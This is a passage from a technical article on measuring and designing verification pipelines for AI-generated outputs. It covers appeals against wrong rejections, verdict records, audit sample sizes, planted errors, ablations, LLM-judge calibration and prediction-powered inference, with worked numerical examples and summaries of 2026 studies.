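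A formal proof can have similar authority. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* that once a proof compiles, only the main statement and its definitions still need review. An objection to a step inside the formal proof then has little force, but an objection to a definition or to the accompanying written proof could still be right.

A passing test suite carries less weight than a failing test. Passing isn't enough to override a judge who points to a date the tests didn't cover, or a maintainer who thinks the code will be impossible to maintain.

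A grounded check also shouldn't prevail when the dispute is about its own reference. If Chandra and colleagues had let the original answer key decide, they would have marked several correct answers wrong. The calendar tests likewise can't show whether the developers copied the leap-year table correctly.

### Two proposals for dividing the decisions

In the review system for research that Liu and colleagues proposed in April 2026, software and models can stop a paper from reaching human reviewers if it fails the structural checks, or if its claims remain obviously under-supported after a model's critique. Some other findings are only advice for the human reviewers, such as a warning that the paper's record of the research contains no failed attempts. The reviewers also receive the results of the re-run experiments.

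It makes sense to give software the final say when the link between a claim and its experiment is missing. Giving it the final say on the critique is riskier, because a model can misjudge whether evidence supports a claim, and the people who might notice the error would never see the paper. The experiments Liu and colleagues summarise test how well agents understand, reproduce and extend research in a new format. They don't test whether this review process leads to better decisions, so the process remains a proposal.

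*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, November 2026) leaves more of the decisions to people. The proposal separates a researcher's claim from the artefact that a tool checks, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script. Each tool works from a fixed list of claims and writes its own version of them, so it can't copy another tool's misreading. An auditor, which can be a model, then looks for differences between the artefacts and the claims.

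A person decides at four points:

- Before the run, they state the claims and what would count as acceptance.
- After the tools finish, they review how the system interpreted ambiguous claims.
- After the audit, they rule on each difference between a claim and its artefact. They can order another attempt, accept the result with a label, approve a changed claim, or stop and list the gaps.
- At the end, they accept or reject the verdicts.

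In one example, the claim was that the largest value of *x*e⁻ˣ, for *x* of at least 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The system therefore split the claim into two readings. The Wolfram Language and Lean both refuted the claim that the maximum is exactly 0.37, and both proved that it rounds to 0.37. MATLAB couldn't settle either reading. A majority vote among the tools wouldn't help, because only the claim's author knows which reading they meant.

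That run covered two claims and ended before the audit, so this design is also untested. One model wrote the versions for all three tools, and it could misread a claim the same way each time. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that such a claim would seem fine and that only a person who knows the intended meaning would notice the misreading.

The Erdős results support asking a person to decide how a problem should be interpreted before the run, since 50 valid proofs answered questions that nobody meant to ask. That early decision isn't enough on its own, because some of the flawed questions looked fine until experts examined the solutions.

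### Appeals against a wrong rejection

A correct output that fails a check may be lost if there is no way to appeal the rejection. Chandra and colleagues had no formal appeal procedure, but their recheck worked like one. Agarwal's agents rejected the real flaw in lcms2, and the finding survived only because somebody could override them.

Rejected outputs are mostly wrong, so an appeal should require stronger evidence than the original submission did, not just a second opinion. In the first batch, Check A rejects 30 correct outputs and 320 wrong ones. If all 350 were appealed to Check B, and its errors were independent of Check A's, Check B would release 27 correct outputs and 96 wrong ones. Only 22% of the released outputs would be correct.

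An appeal should identify a specific mistake in the rejection and include evidence that others can check. For the calendar patch, that evidence could be an official statement of the leap-year rule that contradicts a test's expected result. Someone who took no part in the rejection should then decide the appeal. The output has to stay the same during the appeal, because a changed output is a revision and needs the full set of checks.

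A model can write a plausible appeal against every rejection, so appeals should count towards the limit on attempts. If an appeal succeeds because a test or answer key was wrong, the pipeline should also reopen other rejections that relied on it. Otherwise, the correction would help only the outputs whose rejections were appealed.

### What the record of a verdict needs

Nobody can properly review an appeal if the record says only "failed". A usable record for one version of the calendar patch might look like this:

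| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Patch version 3, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Specification | Gregorian calendar for all years, chosen by the developers before testing |
| Check | Test suite version 12, completed without a crash |
| Verdict | Fail |
| Evidence | The program accepts 29 February 2100, and the script that shows this is attached |
| Other verdicts | A judge approved the patch without seeing the test result |
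| Decision | A developer let the test overrule the judge and returned the patch for revision |
| History | Two earlier versions, which failed for other reasons |

Proposals for research review include many of the same items. Liu and colleagues' certificate identifies the work and records the level of checking it passed, the time, the computing environment and the result for each claim. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, proposes adding the resources used, any human interventions and the history of reviews. Abouzaid and colleagues published the referees' reports with the editors' reasons, so outsiders can see how the editors reached one decision from two conflicting reports.

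A verdict needs more than two values. Eigner and colleagues use "not proven" when a faithful attempt at a proof failed, and "undecided" when nobody can establish whether the tool checked the right claim. Neither verdict means that the claim was refuted. Recording both as "rejected" would hide the fact that the first claim needs more work on its proof, while the second needs its author to clarify what it means.

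Acceptances need equally full records because they can be wrong too. Within days of releasing its 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. A reader who has built on one of those papers needs to know which version the original acceptance covered.

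## Measuring whether the whole pipeline works

With complete records, a pipeline's developers can check how often its final decisions are right. They can't work this out from the scores of the separate stages, because each stage changes what the next one receives.

Suppose Check A tests the first batch of 600 correct and 400 wrong outputs, and a model revises the 350 that fail, of which 320 are wrong and 30 are correct. The model repairs 80 of the wrong outputs and turns the other 240 into different wrong outputs. It makes 5 of the correct ones wrong and leaves 25 unchanged. Check A then rejects the unchanged outputs again and tests the new versions with its usual error rates. Writing or revising an output costs $1, and each check costs 10 cents.

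| Measure | Check only | Check, revision and recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 570 | 646 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 80 | 129 |
| Precision of acceptance | 87.7% | 83.4% |
| Originally correct outputs lost | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs repaired | – | 80 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | – | 5 |
| Cost per accepted correct output | $1.93 | $2.30 |

Precision falls because 245 wrong outputs get another chance to pass, even though the check is no worse than before and the reviser repairs far more outputs than it spoils. Revision adds 76 correct outputs at about $5 each, along with 49 wrong ones. To decide whether that is worthwhile, developers need all of these measures and the delay per accepted correct output, including any time spent waiting for a person.

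Where a check sits can matter more than how good it is. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested a pipeline in which several models contribute to a report in turn. Without checks, 60.7% of errors remained at the end. A numerical check on the finished report reduced this only to 58.4%, because no later model could make corrections. Checks between the stages reduced it to 16.2%. The final check would have been more useful if the pipeline had been able to reject the report.

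Information can also disappear between stages. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) found that this loss lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 percentage points, with the model and each stage's instructions held fixed. A stage's own score may not reveal the problem. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), degrading the inputs made more outputs follow the required format, but fewer stages performed their task correctly.

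### How many accepted outputs to audit

The most direct test is to take a random sample of accepted outputs and have experts check them. Suppose the developers want to show that fewer than 1% are wrong. If exactly 1% were wrong, a sample of *n* would contain no errors with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

So they need 299 audits with no errors. If they find one error in the 299, they can say only that fewer than about 1.6% are wrong. A plan that allows for one error needs 473 audits.

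A good pipeline can easily fail this test. If 0.5% of its accepted outputs are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 299 audits is only 22%.

The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to turn mathematics problems into programs that generate new versions of the problems, with answers. Auditors found no errors in 209 new versions, which puts the error rate below 1.4% with 95% confidence. But several versions can come from one program and share its mistakes. Counting each of the 149 programs once raises the limit to 2.0%.

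An audit's results apply only to the kind of output it sampled. When Cheng and colleagues' system made problems harder instead of just varying them, auditors initially accepted only 75.4% of the problems that had passed the automatic checks (1,733 of 2,299).

### Why rejected outputs need an audit too

An audit of accepted outputs can't reveal correct outputs that the pipeline rejected. Auditing mainly rejected outputs distorts the measured rates unless the results are weighted. Suppose the developers audit all 350 outputs that Check A rejected, but only 65 of the 650 it accepted. They find 320 wrong outputs among the rejected ones and 8 among the accepted ones, so the check seems to have caught 320 of 328 wrong outputs, or 98%. But each accepted output in the sample represents ten, so the 8 wrong ones represent about 80, and the check really caught about 320 of 400, or 80%. Without the same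 weighting, the false rejection rate would look like 34% instead of 5%.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used disagreement among models to flag questions whose official answers might be wrong. A model with web search then checked 998 of the flagged questions and confirmed 238 errors. The paper says this 23.8% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark, because the filter had picked out suspicious questions.

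In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited both groups in a medical pipeline. One model answers a question from memory, and another splits the answer into claims and checks them against European heart guidelines. The first model then rewrites any claims the checker refuted, up to three times. The researchers ran 160 questions through four search set-ups, three times each, for 1,920 answers.

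The checker marked 606 claims as refuted on its first pass, and 284 of them (47%) did contradict the guidelines. The checker was wrong about another 235, and the rest agreed with a different source or an older guideline. The checker still flagged 49 real errors in the final answers, and revision had introduced 17 of them.

Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this counts only claims that the checker still refuted. An internist also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. The sample consisted of all 11 accepted claims that a second model disputed and 89 of the 289 that it didn't. Three of the disputed claims and two of the others were wrong. Weighting these results to represent all 300 accepted claims gives an error rate of about 3.2%.

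That comes to about 452 wrong claims among the 14,274 accepted, or roughly one for every four answers. Most of these errors probably stayed in the answers, because the reviser was asked to fix only refuted claims. The true share of answers with an error could therefore be far above 1.7%. Together, the two audits also suggest that the checker's first pass caught only about 39% of the wrong claims (284 of 736). Both estimates are rough, because the number of wrong accepted claims could plausibly be from 95 to 963.

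Small audits of rejected items leave similar uncertainty. *One note in three* (2026) counts errors in clinical notes written by AI, using a panel of models to confirm or reject each suspected error. Clinicians agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed errors in one sample and all 12 in another. They also agreed with all 13 rejections they reviewed, but that result would not be surprising even if as many as a fifth of the panel's rejections were wrong.

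*Verify What Matters* (2026) describes a human audit of 1,177 checks in a video-generation system. People confirmed 99.7% of the acceptances and 92.5% of the 31 flags. But errors were rare, as fabricated references are, so accepting everything would have been almost as accurate, at about 97%.

### Planting known errors

Developers can measure detection faster by planting errors. For the calendar program, they could insert the incorrect rule that every fourth year is a leap year and count how often the pipeline rejects the patch. They should submit the correct version too, since a pipeline that rejects everything would catch every planted error. *Pipeline Verification*, a guide to testing a software review process, gives a small example in which a reviewer blocked a planted security hole and passed the corrected code.

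Results from planted errors can mislead if those errors are easier to find than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* compared the two on the same 42 hardware designs. Twelve models missed 28 of 504 natural errors but only 9 of 504 planted ones. A likely reason is that a planted error changes one visible symbol, while a model's own error is in code written to look right.

Asking experts whether planted errors look natural only partly tests how realistic those errors are. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experts could not reliably tell planted bugs from natural ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of model-written student programs for human work, but 68% of the model's errors were faults in conditions and boundaries, while real students made a wider range of mistakes. A pipeline could therefore catch all the planted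 errors and still miss other kinds of error.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, planted omissions in clinical notes. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 44% failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Real notes repeat facts, so a test made only of complete omissions would be unrepresentative. When Fox and colleagues moved to notes from commercial products, none of the pass marks they had set using the planted errors worked.

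Results also need a breakdown by type of output. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested a verifier on 400 valid and 800 invalid outputs. The verifier rejected only six valid outputs, or 1.5%, but all six were among the 24 valid outputs that contained geometric shapes, so it wrongly rejected a quarter of that type.

Scoring can also be unfair to the reviewer. In Song's experiments, only the five planted errors counted, so when a reviewer found a real flaw that was already in the work, its finding was counted as false.

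### Removing one stage at a time

Developers can measure what a stage contributes by running the pipeline without it, a test called an ablation. Both versions should receive the same outputs, so that chance differences between outputs don't affect the comparison. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) did this wherever possible. Its method rewrites a proof in structured blocks, checks each block, and has a final model call reassess the alleged errors. When the final call had to accept the alleged errors, the method did worse than a single model judging the whole proof, so the block checks were useful only when a later stage could overrule them.

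Missing results can make an ablation misleading. In *It's Not the Size* (2026), the full pipeline completed 20 of 24 tasks (83%). The version without verification and recovery appeared to do better, completing 20 of 22 (91%), but only because two runs had crashed and weren't scored. Counting those runs as failures would give both versions the same 83%.

Removing stages one at a time also hides overlap. If two checks catch exactly the same faults, removing either one lets no additional faults through, so both seem useless. Removing both would let all of those faults through. Where stages are likely to overlap, developers should therefore also test the pipeline with all of them removed at once.

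*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) examines a system that answers questions from databases and uses a confidence score to decide whether to show each answer, show it with a warning, or withhold it. The original score combined several checks, and the system withheld 49.0% of correct answers on the Spider benchmark. Most of the useful information came from how often five attempts at a question gave the same result. A new rule based on that agreement, with checks that could only lower the score, withheld 8.8% of correct answers. Of the answers shown without a warning under the new rule, 95.7% were correct, compared with 92.6% of all answers.

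Agreement alone ranked correct answers above wrong ones slightly better than agreement combined with the checks, though the difference could be chance. The checks also reduced the number of answers shown without a warning. They may still be worth having for rare, serious faults, but that benefit needs to be shown in a test designed to measure it.

### How Dr-CiK calibrated its judges

*Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that search documents for information to use in forecasts. Models generate the documents in several stages, and a separate judge model checks each stage. Before Tang and colleagues used the judges, seven people reviewed outputs from four stages of 12 trial tasks, producing 117 review records. Tang and colleagues then revised each judge's instructions until the judge was at least as strict as the human majority.

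In nearly all comparable cases, the final judges either agreed with the majority or rejected something it had accepted. This standard counts a false rejection as a success, so it reveals little about how much good work the judges reject. Agreement may also be lower on new outputs, since the researchers had adjusted the instructions to fit these labels. They also report that, on a different task, three other judge models agreed with the default one on 88% to 92% of 1,518 items, which measures agreement between models rather than with people.

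Erring towards rejection makes sense here because a rejected document only leads to another attempt, up to a limit of five rounds. In other settings, strictness can cause too many false rejections. In a calibration test on 50 items, Cheng and colleagues' judge made one false acceptance and three false rejections when it had to get four of five verdicts right. Requiring all five removed the false acceptance but raised the false rejections to 14.

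Tang and colleagues' pipeline left many gaps in its finished documents despite high pass rates at each stage. Their judge passed most outputs at the first attempt, including 98.6% of the extracted evidence and 94.0% of the supporting documents. A later audit hid 908 facts and tested whether a model could recover them from the finished documents. The model fully recovered 769, or 85%. The researchers repaired the documents behind the other 139, which then passed.

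### Correcting many verdicts with a few human labels

People can rarely label enough outputs to measure a pipeline precisely, while a model can judge thousands but may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two. The simplest version is

estimated accuracy = judge's pass rate on all outputs − (judge's pass rate − human pass rate on a labelled sample)

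Suppose a judge passes 78% of 10,000 outputs. People label another 200 chosen at random and find 140 (70%) correct, while the judge passes 160 (80%) of them. The judge's pass rate on this sample is 10 points too high, so the estimated share of correct outputs among the 10,000 is 78 − 10 = 68%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 78% | ±0.8 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 70% | ±6.4 points |
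| Both combined | 68% | ±5.2 points |

The combined margin assumes that the judge passed 25 outputs that people failed and failed 5 that people passed. Under that assumption, adding the judge's verdicts reduces the margin as much as about 90 extra human labels would. Using the judge alone gives the smallest margin, but that margin is centered on the wrong number.

The method needs a random sample of all the outputs, including those the judge labels with confidence. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) tried accepting a model's confident labels unchecked and sampling only the rest. Errors among the accepted labels then biased the total, and the stated margin of error didn't account for them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the judge must not have learned from the labelled sample, because its errors would then look smaller than they are.

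Combining a poor judge's verdicts with human labels can make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the verdicts less weight when they are uninformative. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends at least 15 human labels and advises against using a judge if its squared correlation with human labels is below 0.2.

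Arawjo also found that, for many measures of agreement, uncorrected scores are most likely to produce a false finding when the judge and humans agree almost perfectly. A likely reason is that such a judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system can look statistically significant.

An alternative is the earlier formula based on the judge's two error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples. But *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labelled sample differs from the outputs being measured. The error-rate formula still works when the two have different shares of correct outputs, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both.

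### When the auditors make mistakes

All these calculations assume that the human labels are correct. If auditors notice only half of the wrong outputs, 299 audits without a reported error show that fewer than 2% are wrong, and it takes 598 to show that fewer than 1% are. If auditors wrongly object to 1% of correct outputs, even a perfect pipeline has only a 5% chance of completing 299 audits without a reported error. A second expert should therefore check every alleged error and some of the outputs that the first auditor passed.

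*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) corrects for auditors' mistakes by applying the same error-rate formula to them. Suppose auditors pass 99.5% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones. If they pass 98% of the accepted outputs they check, about 97% of accepted outputs are actually correct, so the error rate is about 3% rather than 2%. Measuring the auditors' error rates requires more reliable labels, perhaps from several experts with plenty of time.

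*One note in three* cites a company's study in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the reviewer's findings may be false, but the clinicians may also have missed many errors. Venkat and Anjali's results have a different weakness, since a model supplied the labels and people had checked only ten of the Spider answers.

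### Whether another stage is worth adding

Cai and colleagues say that each additional verification stage brings smaller gains while cost, delay and compounding errors grow, but don't measure this. Masimov and colleagues' repeated runs offer some evidence. In their best search set-up, one run caught on average 24 of the 59 distinct errors that an expert had confirmed. Their figures imply that a second run would add 14 and a third would add 9. Each run also adds false alarms. The 59 include only errors that at least one run flagged, so the true detection rates are lower.

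Even the third run was useful there because the checker's verdicts varied so much. In *RTLReviewBench*, taking the majority of five verdicts from the same model lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.3 percentage points, because all five verdicts were identical for 93% to 94% of items. A majority of three different models only matched the best single model, at 97.4%. A new stage is worth adding only if, on a labelled sample, it catches errors that the other stages miss.

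### What published pipelines report

Few of the pipelines described so far have results for every measure in the first table of this section.

| Pipeline | Main results reported | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' POPPER | Both error rates for final decisions, and the effect of removing the relevance screen | The share of true claims in real use |
| Masimov and colleagues | Audits of accepted and flagged claims, with repairs and damage | The effect of removing each stage |
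| Venkat and Anjali | Accuracy of shown answers, correct answers withheld, and the effect of removing parts | Human labels |
| Feng and colleagues' Aletheia | Precision of accepted proofs | Correct proofs that the verifier rejected |
| Tang and colleagues | Results by stage, and an audit of finished documents | Good work that the judges rejected |
| Agarwal's Refute-or-Promote | Rejections by stage, and defects confirmed by maintainers | Real defects rejected, and the effect of removing each stage |

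Figures for cost and delay per accepted correct output are especially hard to find. Masimov and colleagues report that one run of their pipeline costs about 1.7 cents per answer, so three runs would cost about 5 cents. These figures exclude the time of any doctor who reviews the answers, which would probably cost far more.
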